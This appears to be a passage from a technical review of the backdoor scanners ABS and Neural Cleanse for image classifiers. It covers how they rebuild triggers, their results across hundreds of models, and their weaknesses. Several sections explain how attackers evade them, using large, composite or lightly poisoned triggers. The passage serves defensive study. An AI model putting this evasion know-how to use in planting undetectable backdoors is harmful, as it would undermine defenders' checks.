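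ABS could in principle compute every turning point exactly, layer by layer. This includes convolutional and pooling layers, which can be rewritten as ordinary layers with many zero weights. But the number of pieces can grow quickly with depth. With $N$ neurons per layer, the first layer after α can create up to $N$ turning points, each stretch between them can gain up to $N$ more in the next layer, and after $k$ layers there can be on the order of $N^k$. Three layers of 100 neurons allow about a million pieces for one neuron and one image. Real networks have far fewer, but the exact version still took hours on a complex network such as ResNet.

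In practice, ABS samples the functions instead. It starts at α's activation on the image and moves outwards in both directions, running the later layers at each step. A ReLU activation cannot go below 0, so the lower end is known. The activation has no upper limit, so ABS keeps sampling upwards until every label's score has changed at a constant rate for several samples. It then takes exponentially larger steps to confirm that the rate stays the same, and stops.

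A narrow peak can still fall between two samples. If three neighbouring samples do not lie close to a straight line, ABS takes more samples between them. This misses the peak in the function above, because samples at 20, 40, 60 and 80 all give 0.1 and so lie on a line. ABS therefore samples different labels at different points. If it samples "airplane" at 30, 50, 70 and 90, the score of 0.1 at 70 is far off the line, and the extra samples it takes there also expose the peak for "car". This works because the labels' scores are sums over the same inner neurons, so they tend to bend in the same places.

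### Choosing which neurons to investigate

ABS narrows the millions of neurons in a large network to a short list. For each neuron and each label, it measures how far the peak of the stimulation function lies above the label's original score on every available image that doesn't already have that label. It keeps the smallest of these rises as the neuron's effect on the label. Then it ranks the neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest effects.

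These invented figures for three neurons show why it uses both steps:

| Neuron | Rise in "car" on an airplane image | Rise in "car" on a truck image | Smallest rise for "car" | Smallest rise for the next-best label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Feature shared by two labels | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Effective on some images only | 15 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking neurons by their highest single peak would put the last neuron first. A backdoor should work on any image, so the method uses each neuron's smallest rise across images, which rules out the last neuron. The shared-feature neuron passes that step, but the small gap between the two labels it raises most rules it out. Liu and colleagues found a shared-feature neuron in a CIFAR-10 network that raised label 7 about as much as label 0, while a compromised neuron in a network of the same type raised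 only label 0.

The written criterion for ABS requires a neuron to have a consistent effect within a specific range of activations, but the published algorithm compares only the heights of the peaks. A neuron whose effect peaks at an activation of 70 on one image and 300 on another can still rank highly. In the experiments, ABS passed the ten highest-ranked neurons to the next stage.

### Rebuilding the trigger

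A high peak shows what would happen if a neuron reached a certain activation, but not whether any image can produce that activation. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a backdoored digit classifier in which a harmless neuron and a compromised one had similar stimulation functions, so both became candidates. When they ran the network on all its images, including the poisoned ones, the harmless neuron never exceeded 1.8, which was too low to raise the label's score, while poisoned images raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

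ABS has no poisoned images, so it tries to create one. For each candidate it searches for a patch with a mask $m$ and a pattern, much as Neural Cleanse does, but it minimises a different cost:

$$\text{cost} = w_1 f_2 - w_2 f_1 + w_3\,|m|$$

Here $f_1$ is the candidate neuron's activation on the stamped image. It has a minus sign, so raising the activation lowers the cost. The term $f_2$ measures how much the stamp changes the other neurons in the same layer. Keeping it low recreates the conditions of the stimulation test, in which those neurons stayed still. The third term favours small patches, as in Neural Cleanse. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the balance between the three. (A fourth term, which rewards similarity to the original image, matters when the trigger is an image filter.)

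If the mask size $|m|$ exceeds a limit, which the code calls max_mask_size, a further term $w_{\text{large}}\,|m|$ is added to the loss. Its weight is very large, so the mask can exceed the limit only briefly during optimisation. Liu and colleagues set the limit to 6% of the image in all experiments except those on trigger size. For a CIFAR-10 image of 1,024 pixels, this is about 61 pixels.

The second term is there because the activations of neurons in an ordinary network are hard to change separately. Several neurons respond to the same part of an image, so a patch that activates one more strongly also changes the others, which can cancel the first neuron's effect on the label. Liu and colleagues call this confounding. They argue that it is much weaker for a compromised neuron, because the trigger has to work on every image, regardless of the other neurons' activations.

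Their measurements fit this account. In their CIFAR-10 Network in Network (NiN) models, reconstructed patches raised the activation of compromised neurons by up to 102 times its original value, and the highest label score went from 10 to 113. For the rejected candidates, the increase was at most 7.6 times and the score went from 9 to 18. But they used the reconstructed patches' performance to decide which candidates were compromised, so some difference between the groups was bound to appear.

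ABS's cost function does not include the target label. Neural Cleanse directly optimises the score of the label it is investigating, while ABS only increases a neuron's activation and depends on the label's score rising with it. The cost function also rewards any increase in activation, even one past the peak that the stimulation test found. In the invented function above, a patch that pushed α to 100 would overshoot the peak and leave the "car" score at 0.1. This evidently wasn't a serious problem in the networks of the original test, but for a later version Liu, the first author of the ABS paper, added a term that also raises the target label's score.

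In the paper's example, the optimiser finds a patch that moves α from 20 to 70 and leaves β at 0. The score for "car" rises from 0.1 to 1.2, and the network now labels the airplane image "car". ABS then stamps the same patch on the other images. The network labels them all "car", so ABS reports a backdoor.

### From a patch to a verdict

The attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger (REASR) is the share of images that the model assigns to the target label when the reconstructed patch is added. Liu and colleagues used 30% of the available images to reconstruct the patch and the rest to measure REASR. With only ten images for CIFAR-10, a single image changes the score by at least ten percentage points. Liu's page for the released code offers a set of 50 images as a more stable alternative.

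In the paper, ABS also computes the REASR for 100 randomly chosen neurons and reports a backdoor if a candidate's score is an outlier among them. The main results give raw scores rather than verdicts, because the verdicts depend on further settings. Qiu and colleagues, who reran the released code, report that it uses a fixed cut-off of 88%.

Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate and compares trigger sizes across labels, while ABS limits the trigger size and measures the success rate. ABS doesn't need any label's trigger to be unusually small compared with the others, so having many infected labels is not in itself a problem for it.

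Liu and colleagues call ABS "trigger size agnostic" based on its results, but the size budget reintroduces an assumption about size. A patch counts as evidence only if it is effective within the budget, and a defender must choose the budget without knowing the trigger. A low budget can exclude the attacker's trigger, and a high one leaves more room for patterns that work on clean models. Two years later, *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which has the same first author as the ABS paper, said that both Neural Cleanse and ABS assume very small injected triggers.

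The other settings seem to matter less. On backdoored NiN networks, changing $w_2$ or $w_3$ by a factor of 100 in either direction left the average REASR at 98%.

### Results on 321 models

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, many more than the six backdoored models used to evaluate Neural Cleanse. They trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves, with nine triggers: five coloured patches, two faint patterns over the whole image and two photo filters. Most of the patches covered about 6% of the image. For each patch and filter on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they trained three models, with 1%, 9% and 50% of the training images poisoned. The other seven models came from earlier work and included the three American traffic-sign networks from BadNets.

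The table compares the highest REASR of any clean model with the lowest REASR the paper reports for any attack on the same kind of network. VGG and ResNet are two common families of image networks.

| Dataset and network | Clean models | Highest REASR, clean | Lowest REASR, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 20 | 80% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 20 | 80% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 20 | 60% | 90% |
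| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 20 | 60% | 90% |
| GTSRB, NiN | 20 | 33% | 97% |
| GTSRB, VGG | 20 | 65% | 95% |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 20 | 53% | 93% |
| ImageNet, VGG | 1 | 20% | 90% |
| Faces (VGG-Face) | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| Age from a photograph | 1 | 38% | 100% |
| American traffic signs | 1 | 5% | 77% |

Most scores for backdoored models were 100%, and nearly all were at least 90%. The lowest, 77%, was for the BadNets network with the bomb sticker. Reconstruction is harder for that network because it has to find signs in a street scene as well as classify them, but its score is still far above the 5% for its clean counterpart.

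The margin is smallest for the first two CIFAR-10 networks, where the difference between 80% and 90% may be a single test image. But only 2 of the 20 clean VGG models reached 80%, and most were below 65%. The clean models with high scores contained strong natural features that worked much like a trigger. The last four datasets had only one clean model each, too few to estimate reliably how often ABS would raise a false alarm on them.

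ABS also worked fairly well when the researchers gave it no images. They generated a substitute image for each label from the network itself, as the inventors of the Trojan Attack had done, and tried this on the 23 backdoored CIFAR-10 NiN networks. The REASR fell below 80% for only three of them. The researchers don't claim that this would work in general.

They then scanned 30 published models of unknown origin, 15 that estimate a person's age group and 15 that classify gender, and tested each reconstructed patch on 1,000 images. In one age model, a patch caused 88% of images to be classified as aged 25 to 32. The next-highest score among the age models was 57%, so that model looks suspicious, or at least faulty, as Liu and colleagues put it. The highest score among the gender models was 86%, but the others ranged from 55% to 83%. High scores seem to be normal when there are only two labels,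 so a fixed cut-off that suits one task may be wrong for another. Nobody knows whether any of the 30 models had a backdoor, so the scan can't show whether ABS was right.

### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

The paper also tests Neural Cleanse on the backdoored models, once with one image per label and once with the full training set. It reports both sets of results for triggers that are patches or faint patterns. The running times are from the tests with one image per label.

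| Dataset and network | ABS: average REASR | Neural Cleanse: detection rate, one image per label | Neural Cleanse: detection rate, full training set | ABS: seconds | Neural Cleanse: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 98% | 22% | 67% | 115 | 330 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 98% | 27% | 60% | 300 | 820 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 340 | 740 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 1,270 | 1,370 |
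| GTSRB, NiN | 100% | 22% | 78% | 234 | 15,800 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 99% | 22% | 60% | 560 | 30,200 |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 98% | 33% | 67% | 1,580 | 50,400 |
| GTSRB, LeNet | 100% | 0% | 100% | 220 | 1,256 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 95% | over 96 hours | over 96 hours | 4,920 | over 96 hours |
| Faces (VGG-Face) | 100% | over 96 hours | over 96 hours | 18,300 | over 96 hours |
| Age from a photograph | 100% | 0% | 0% | 400 | 417 |

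The percentages measure different things for the two methods, although the paper presents both as detection accuracy. For Neural Cleanse, the percentage is the share of runs on backdoored models in which the flagged labels included the true target. For ABS, it is the average REASR, the share of images that the reconstructed triggers redirected. If ten backdoored models all had a REASR of 90%, a cut-off of 88% would detect all ten and a cut-off of 95% would detect none, but the table would show 90% in both cases.

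Some of the ABS figures also don't match the paper's detailed results. The scores for the three BadNets networks are 97%, 77% and 98%, which average about 91%, but the comparison lists 100%. The comparison lists 95% for ImageNet, although the detailed scores for patches and faint patterns are all 100%.

ABS's detection rate can still be estimated. With the 88% cut-off in the released code, ABS would have raised no false alarms, because no clean model in the test scored above 80%, but it would have missed the bomb network. The paper gives only one score for each group of three models, so ABS might also have missed a few others. It would probably have done much better than Neural Cleanse on these models even if both methods had been judged by the same measure. But the triggers were about as large as Neural Cleanse can handle, and the test used one image per label, the setting that Liu and colleagues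 designed ABS for. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the backdoors with all 50,000 training images and 20% with ten.

The Artificial Brain Stimulation paper tried to improve Neural Cleanse's results with few images by changing its settings. On VGG networks, the best setting raised detection of patches and faint patterns from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean models that it classified correctly fell from 100% to 72%.

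The difference in speed depends mainly on the number of labels. Neural Cleanse needs one reconstruction per label, so 43 for GTSRB, while ABS makes ten regardless of the number of labels. ABS was 67 times as fast as Neural Cleanse for the NiN network on GTSRB, but at most three times as fast on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels.

The stimulation test is often the slowest part of ABS, and its running time is proportional to the total number of neurons, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. On the face network, the test took 18,000 of the 18,300 seconds. Liu and colleagues compared ABS with a version of Neural Cleanse that scans every label in full. Wang and colleagues describe a faster version, which would presumably have narrowed the gap in running time on face recognition.

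In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared both methods on the models from the first round of TrojAI, and ABS's advantage disappeared. ABS classified 67% of the models correctly with an AUC of 0.70, while Neural Cleanse reached 72% and 0.73. ABS was only slightly faster, at 543 seconds per model against 624.

The result was very different on 14 ImageNet networks, half of them clean and half with Trojan Attack backdoors. ABS made no mistakes and took about 1.4 hours per model, while Neural Cleanse got 71% right and took about two and a half days. The Trojan Attack builds its backdoor around a chosen neuron, which is the kind of backdoor ABS is designed to find. That can't fully explain ABS's accuracy, because ABS was also right about every model in a set of ImageNet networks with a different kind of backdoor that works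 on only one source label. Those scans took about four and a half days each.

### When one neuron isn't enough

ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. Liu and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it has caused more trouble than their others. If several neurons have to act together, none of them stands out in the stimulation test. ABS could stimulate groups instead, but the number of groups grows quickly. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and Liu and colleagues had no good way of guessing which ones to try.

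In the ABS paper's own models, ABS found between two and eight compromised neurons per model on average, and any one of them was enough to rebuild a working trigger. Reconstructing triggers from all the compromised neurons at once, which was tried on 15 of the NiN models, gave results that looked no better than those from one neuron.

ABS did much worse when Qiu and colleagues tested it on ordinary data poisoning. They trained VGG16 and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using the same small white triggers as in their tests of Neural Cleanse, and poisoned 50%, 11% or 1.5% of the training images. The trigger worked on over 99% of images in every backdoored network. At 50% poisoning, the ABS scores revealed the backdoor. At 11% and 1.5%, the scores fell below the 88% cut-off and were close to those of clean networks.

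They suggest that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in one or a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many. They conclude that the one-neuron assumption rarely holds in practice. If they are right, this would be a serious weakness in Artificial Brain Stimulation, because attackers usually poison a few per cent of the data or less.

This is hard to reconcile with the original results, where the groups of three models included some with 1% and 9% poisoning and still scored close to 100%. Qiu and colleagues point out that the ABS paper doesn't say whether its single score for each group is the best of the three. If it is an average, a score of 100% means ABS rebuilt a perfect trigger at every poisoning rate. Part of the disagreement could come from the software, since according to Liu's page the released version works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some network structures.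 Qiu and colleagues must have adapted it for GTSRB, but they saw the same failure on CIFAR-10. They trained only four networks at each poisoning rate, so the evidence is fairly limited on both sides.

ABS can also fail when a compromised neuron does exist. Shen and colleagues describe a backdoored model from the first TrojAI round in which the compromised neuron ranked only 134th in the stimulation test. ABS tried the top ten, reconstructed nothing useful and missed the backdoor. A list long enough to include this neuron would have required more than 13 times as many reconstructions.

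ABS also assumes that each target label has only one trigger, and that this trigger works on almost any image. An attacker might combine several triggers, or use one that works on only 80% of images, and Liu and colleagues left both cases to future work. They tested ABS on a CIFAR-10 network with ten backdoors, each of which made the network classify images of one label as the next label on the list. With five extra images per label, ABS reconstructed working triggers for nine of the ten. But in a clean network it also found a patch that moved every test image of one source label to "deer". It would therefore have raised a false alarm, because a patch that has to work on only one label's images is easier to find, even in a network with no backdoor.

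Liu and colleagues also tested ABS against three attacks designed with knowledge of it. ABS still detected the backdoored models after they extended the list of candidate neurons from 10 to 40.

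## What happens when the injected trigger is large?

In the invented ten-label example, the infected label's trigger had a norm of 15, far below the other nine. Suppose the attacker uses a larger trigger and the norm is 50 instead. The median of the ten norms is still 63 and the scaled deviation is still 7.41, so the infected label's anomaly index is 13 / 7.41, or 1.75, and Neural Cleanse passes the model as clean. The infected label still has the smallest trigger, but the gap is no longer wide enough for the method to flag it. The backdoor works as well as before.

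The largest norm that the test would flag here, about 48, depends almost entirely on the uninfected labels. If the patterns for all nine were twice as large, the limit would rise to about 96, and a norm of 50 would have an index of 5.1. So no single trigger size defeats Neural Cleanse on every classifier, and finding the limit requires experiments.

### Two papers, two limits

Wang and colleagues planted white squares in GTSRB classifiers and increased the size from 4 × 4 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, to 16 × 16, or 25%. The reconstructed triggers grew along with the originals. Neural Cleanse detected squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. Beyond that, the infected label's reconstructed trigger had a norm similar to those of the uninfected labels, and its anomaly index fell below 2. The larger triggers caused no extra false alarms on other labels that might have warned the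 defender.

The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for the digit classifier and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues expect that when a model has more labels, an image must change more to reach an uninfected label, so a larger trigger can still be distinguished. The face network, with 1,283 labels, fits this explanation. The other two datasets give it little support, since going from 10 labels to 43 raised the limit by only about one percentage point.

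Liu and colleagues ran a similar test for the ABS paper and found a much lower limit. On a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none of the larger ones tested, which covered 10% to 25%. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images are both 32 × 32 pixels. Neural Cleanse detected a 196-pixel square on GTSRB but began to fail at about 61 pixels on CIFAR-10.

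The images themselves are a more likely reason for this than the number of labels, because the digit classifier also has ten labels and its limit was 18%. In CIFAR-10's photographs, a wing or a pair of antlers can be a compact pattern that pushes other images towards "airplane" or "deer". If uninfected labels have such patterns, their norms are small, so the infected label's norm stands out less. The same patterns can also lead the optimiser away from the trigger on the infected label, as the wing did in the yellow-rectangle example. *Pick your Poison* also reports a reconstruction on CIFAR-10 that looks like an airplane.

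The two papers also measured detection differently. Wang and colleagues averaged the anomaly index over ten rounds for each trigger size and checked whether the average was above 2. Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse five times and counted how often the flagged labels included the true target. An average above 2 can hide failures in individual rounds. If the index were 3.5 in six rounds and 1.0 in four, the average would be 2.5 and the trigger would count as detected, although Neural Cleanse had missed it in 40% of the rounds. Neural Cleanse may therefore have missed some of the larger GTSRB squares in some rounds.

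Even on GTSRB the papers disagree. In the ABS paper's main comparison, with triggers of around 6% and the full training set, Neural Cleanse detected between 60% and 78% of the backdoors in the GTSRB networks that Liu and colleagues had trained. If the 19% limit applied to those networks, Neural Cleanse should have detected triggers of that size. But the networks were mostly much deeper than the eight-layer network in the original test, and Qiu and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse does badly on deep networks. The comparison also seems to include faint patterns over the whole image, which have a large mask norm even when they are hard to see. A faulty copy of Neural Cleanse is an unlikely explanation, because the copy detected the backdoor in a GTSRB model that Wang and colleagues had published.

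The ABS paper's figures for 6% triggers are also inconsistent. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's detection rate is 40% in the test of trigger size but 60% in the main comparison with the full training set. Elsewhere the paper gives about 67% for CIFAR-10. The triggers differed in shape and colour, and the paper doesn't report how many images Neural Cleanse received in the size test. The drop from 100% for 4% triggers to 40% for 6% triggers may therefore look steeper than it would with more models.

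Liu and colleagues explain the low detection rates they measured for Neural Cleanse by saying its inventors had reported that it was less effective on triggers covering more than 6% of the image. The Neural Cleanse paper gives no such limit. Besides the GTSRB squares, it reports detecting both Trojan Attack models, whose triggers cover 7% of the image.

The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that Neural Cleanse, like most defences, becomes less effective as triggers grow. The two papers agree on this. The largest trigger Neural Cleanse can detect could cover anywhere from about 5% to 39% of the image, depending on the classifier, and a defender with one suspect model has no direct way to find the limit for that model.

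### Why a large trigger can still give itself away

A trigger's size only sets an upper bound on the size of the pattern that the optimiser needs. If a small part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, or an unrelated compact pattern does the same job, Neural Cleanse can find that instead. Wang and colleagues published both norms for their six backdoored models:

| Model | Norm of the original trigger | Norm of the reconstructed trigger | Reconstructed as share of original |
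|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 16% |

The outlier test uses only the norm of the reconstructed trigger. In Trojan Square, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, but the optimiser found a pattern elsewhere in the image, with a norm of 311, that redirected images just as well. If the attacker had used a square twice as large, Neural Cleanse would still have flagged the label as long as some pattern with a norm of about 311 worked.

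Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the shrinkage. The network may not learn the exact shape and colour of the trigger, so a slightly different pattern can activate the backdoor more effectively. The size penalty also removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. Ordinary poisoning makes such redundancy likely, because every stamped training image carries the complete trigger. No training image pairs part of the trigger with the correct label, so the network isn't trained to ignore partial triggers.

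The triggers shrank the most in the two Trojan Attack models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack retraining the network around chosen neurons and also disturbing others, which lets many different patterns set off the backdoor. The optimiser then returns one of the smallest of these patterns.

The GTSRB squares show that large triggers don't always have small substitutes. If a 4 × 4 corner of a 16 × 16 square had been enough to activate the backdoor, the reconstructed norm would have stayed near 16 however large the square became. The norm grew instead, so the network must have learned to respond to a large area of white. White areas are common on road signs, which may be why a small one wasn't enough.

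An attacker can also deliberately make the complete trigger necessary. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that responds only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. It worked on 99.9% of images. After they gave Neural Cleanse the target label and used it to repair the model, the backdoor still worked on 99.82%. ABS failed on this model too. The two shapes needn't be large, but the same kind of training could presumably stop the optimiser from using a small part of a large trigger.

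The same paper tests a large trigger that looks ordinary, a pair of sunglasses on the faces in YouTube Face. Neural Cleanse reconstructed patterns of the wrong size, shape and colour. It was again given the target label for the repair, but the sunglasses still worked on 38% of faces afterwards, down from almost 100%. For a Post-it note on GTSRB signs, which is closer to the triggers Neural Cleanse was designed for, the repair cut the success rate from 99.8% to 12.4% without being given the label.

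Size may not fully explain the difference. A lipstick trigger, which covers much less of the face than sunglasses, still worked on 28% of images after the same assisted repair. Veldanda and Garg tested each trigger at only one size, so their results can't separate the effect of size from the effects of shape or position.

A poor reconstruction of the trigger can still help repair a model somewhat. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) mentions that unlearning can push the attack success rate below 30% even with randomly generated images in place of the trigger, provided the defender knows the target label. By that standard, the repair of the sunglasses model achieved little. *Isolate Trigger* also finds that more precise reconstructions go with better detection and repair, and that triggers covering the full image are significantly harder to detect and remove.

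### Is ABS indifferent to trigger size?

Because ABS doesn't compare labels, a large trigger can't escape detection by having a norm similar to those of the uninfected labels, but it can exceed the size budget. To test the effect, Liu and colleagues planted triggers of seven sizes in CIFAR-10 models and scanned the models with seven budgets. For triggers of 2% and 4%, the REASR (the success rate of the reconstructed trigger) was 100% with every budget. The table gives the REASR for the five larger sizes.

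| Trigger size | Budget 2% | Budget 4% | Budget 6% | Budget 10% | Budget 14% | Budget 19% | Budget 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 23% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14% | 13% | 23% | 33% | 60% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 19% | 15% | 25% | 58% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 65% | 75% | 98% | 100% |

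With the paper's usual budget of 6%, ABS reconstructs triggers of up to 10% perfectly. For triggers of 14%, 19% and 25%, the REASR drops to 33%, 58% and 40%. With the same budget, some clean CIFAR-10 models scored 80% in the main experiments, so the defender would have no reason to suspect these backdoored models.

This is still better than Neural Cleanse's result in the ABS paper's own test on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse missed every 10% trigger, but worse than its result on GTSRB, where it could detect squares of 14% and more. Comparisons across datasets are only rough, though.

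ABS sometimes finds a compact substitute as well. With a budget of 10%, it reached a REASR of 95% on the 19% trigger, but only 60% on the smaller 14% trigger. The result evidently depends on how much of the trigger is needed to activate the backdoor, as well as on how much of the image the trigger covers. The paper doesn't report how many models each entry is based on, so part of this irregularity could be chance.

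Liu and colleagues correctly emphasise that the REASR is at least 85% whenever the budget is at least as large as the trigger. But the released code's cut-off is 88%, so ABS would pass the model with the 14% trigger as clean even with a budget of exactly 14%. The defender would need the next budget up, 19%, to catch it.

ABS can handle large triggers if the defender raises the limit on trigger size. The defender can't do this with Neural Cleanse, because its limit depends on the uninfected labels.

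### How large should the budget be?

A budget of 25% would catch every model in the table, but it might also raise more false alarms. The table contains only backdoored models, so it doesn't show how high clean models score with larger budgets. A 25% budget lets the optimiser change 256 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, enough to draw a recognisable deer's head, and patterns of that kind already produced the 80% scores within about 61 pixels. Scanning with several budgets in turn would have the same drawback, because the largest budget would raise the same false alarms as it would alone.

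The TrojAI competition's organisers made the choice easier by announcing the range of trigger sizes and other details before each round. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examined how much scanners depend on such information. Round 2 included 276 models with polygon-shaped triggers and 552 clean ones. ABS caught 28 of the 276 with its released settings. After its developers adapted it to the announced details, it caught 211, and false alarms rose only from 11 to 14.

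In round 3, the adapted version caught 213 of 251 backdoored models, up from 151, and false alarms fell from 92 to 30. Besides using the trigger size, the adapted version required all the pixels in a reconstructed trigger to have the same colour, because the organisers had said that the polygons would each be a single colour. The gain from knowing the size alone is therefore unclear.

BEAGLE estimates the sizes, positions and colours of triggers from evidence of an earlier attack. It takes a few images that carry the attacker's trigger and separates each into a clean image and a trigger. Cheng and colleagues did this for 20 backdoored TrojAI models. The triggers averaged about 1,317 pixels, or 2.6% of the image, and BEAGLE set scanners to search for masks of between 1,033 and 1,600 pixels. ABS limits only the maximum size, but this range also has a minimum, so the optimisation penalises patterns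 that are too small as well as those that are too large.

Neural Cleanse, with its original settings, caught 170 of the 181 models in rounds 2 and 3 whose polygon triggers worked on images of every label. This supports the size argument for small triggers, at least on these networks. But Neural Cleanse also raised false alarms on 171 of 1,056 clean models. With the settings learned by BEAGLE, which narrow the search, it raised only 40 false alarms but caught fewer of the backdoored models, 154 of the 181.

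A defender with one suspect model and no evidence of an earlier attack can't do the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that tuning a scanner to each kind of attack works only if the defender knows the attack's details in advance. The range they learned also fits only attackers who keep using triggers of about the same size. Reese and colleagues list the need for careful tuning as a limitation of trigger inversion.

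### Do attackers need small triggers?

These limits would matter little if attackers had to use small triggers. Wang and colleagues expect attackers to keep triggers small so that people don't notice them. They limited their own white square to about 1% of the image and placed it where it wouldn't cover a face or a sign. A square covering a quarter of a stop sign would attract attention, and it might hide so much of the sign that a wrong label no longer looked like the result of an attack.

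Liu and colleagues disagree, pointing out that a trigger plays no part in the model's normal operation, so nobody sees it until the attacker uses it. By then the attack is under way, and a conspicuous pattern may not matter. They cite TrojAI's interest in triggers covering 2% to 25% of the image as a sign that researchers take larger triggers seriously.

Their argument works best for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and is weaker for one who wants to walk past the same guarded camera every morning. But even that attacker doesn't necessarily need a small trigger, because a large one can look normal. Veldanda and Garg chose sunglasses for this reason. A guard would think nothing of sunglasses but would find a small white square on someone's cheek odd. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be ways to make a trigger larger but less obvious, and leave the question to later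 work.

The risk of using a large trigger also depends on when someone might see it. An attacker who slips stamped images into another organisation's training data risks people inspecting that data. The defender considered here never sees the training images, so a large trigger adds no risk during training.

Larger triggers can also make the attack more reliable. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) compares trigger sizes for three ways of planting backdoors in object detectors, which locate things in an image as well as naming them. Larger triggers generally worked better. One method succeeded 43% of the time at the largest size setting and 6% at the smallest, which was a tenth of the largest. The paper's own method still succeeded 75% of the time at the smallest size. When the aim was to make objects disappear from the detector's output,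 all three methods succeeded every time at every size.

A capable attacker can therefore make a small trigger work but has little technical reason to prefer one. The main reason to keep it small is the risk that a person will notice it, which varies greatly between uses. An attacker who expects the defender to run Neural Cleanse has a strong reason to use a large trigger, since a plain white square of 16 × 16 pixels was enough to evade Neural Cleanse on GTSRB.

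## What happens when a clean model already has a small trigger?

Neural Cleanse relies on every uninfected label requiring a large pattern, but some uninfected labels need only a small one. A small pattern that nobody planted can make a clean model assign most images to one label. This pattern, called a natural trigger, usually resembles a strong feature of the label, such as a deer's antlers.

A simplified calculation shows how a small trigger can arise in a clean model. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence pixel by pixel. To turn an image into a "deer", a pattern has to raise the "deer" score above the score of the image's current label. If the largest gap between those two scores is 12 points across all images, and each pixel of the pattern adds $a$ points to the "deer" score, the pattern needs $12/a$ pixels to work on every image.

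| Pattern | Points added per pixel | Pixels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak feature of a clean label | 0.2 | 60 |
| Strong feature of a clean label | 0.6 | 20 |
| Injected trigger | 1.0 | 12 |

Here the injected trigger is the smallest, as Neural Cleanse assumes. But the size order depends only on how many points each pixel adds. If each pixel of the injected trigger added 0.4 points, the trigger would need 30 pixels, more than the strong natural feature needs.

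Ordinary training can easily make a natural feature strong. If antlers appear almost only on deer, giving them a large weight helps the network label the training images correctly. No training image shows a truck with antlers and the label "truck", so the network isn't penalised for letting antlers outweigh everything else. Training on poisoned data favours a large weight even more, because a stamped image of a truck still shows the truck, and the trigger has to outweigh it. Injected triggers are therefore likely to be stronger than natural ones on average, but this doesn't limit how strong a natural one can be.

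The success threshold matters too. Suppose 94% of the images have gaps of 8 points or less. The strong feature needs only 14 pixels to flip those, and 6 more to flip the rest. A scanner that requires a 94% success rate will therefore find smaller natural triggers than one that requires 99%.

Real networks aren't linear, so the effect of one pixel depends on its neighbours. An opaque patch also hides part of the original image. The calculation only shows that a natural trigger can be smaller than an injected one, and we need experiments to find out how often this happens.

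### Antlers, and two suspicious face models

In the ABS tests, the highest REASR (the success rate of the reconstructed trigger) for a clean CIFAR-10 model was 80%. Liu and colleagues examined some of the patterns behind these high scores and found that they looked like antlers and made the network classify images as deer. Most of the deer images in CIFAR-10 show antlers, so some of the networks had evidently learned to rely on them.

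In the test with only one source label, a patch made a clean network classify every image as "deer", and the patch again looked like antlers. The other nine labels scored between 0% and 50%. All the scores are multiples of one sixth, so each was probably measured on only six images. The result still fits the linear calculation, because the largest gap among images of one label is usually smaller than among all images. If that gap were 6 points instead of 12, the strong feature would need 10 pixels instead of 20.

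Natural triggers also make it hard to interpret the two highest scores in the scan of 30 downloaded face models, 88% for the ages 25 to 32 and 86% for "female". The age model's ordinary accuracy was 71.2%, close to the 75.3% average of the other age models, so it wasn't simply badly trained, which makes its high score more suspicious. But a clean network with a strong natural feature for that age group could produce the same score, and nobody knows how the model was trained.

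The gender scores may also be inflated. Liu and colleagues tested the patches on 1,000 randomly chosen images and don't mention leaving out images that already had the target label. If they included those images and half the faces were women's, a patch with no effect would score about 50%.

### False alarms and hidden backdoors

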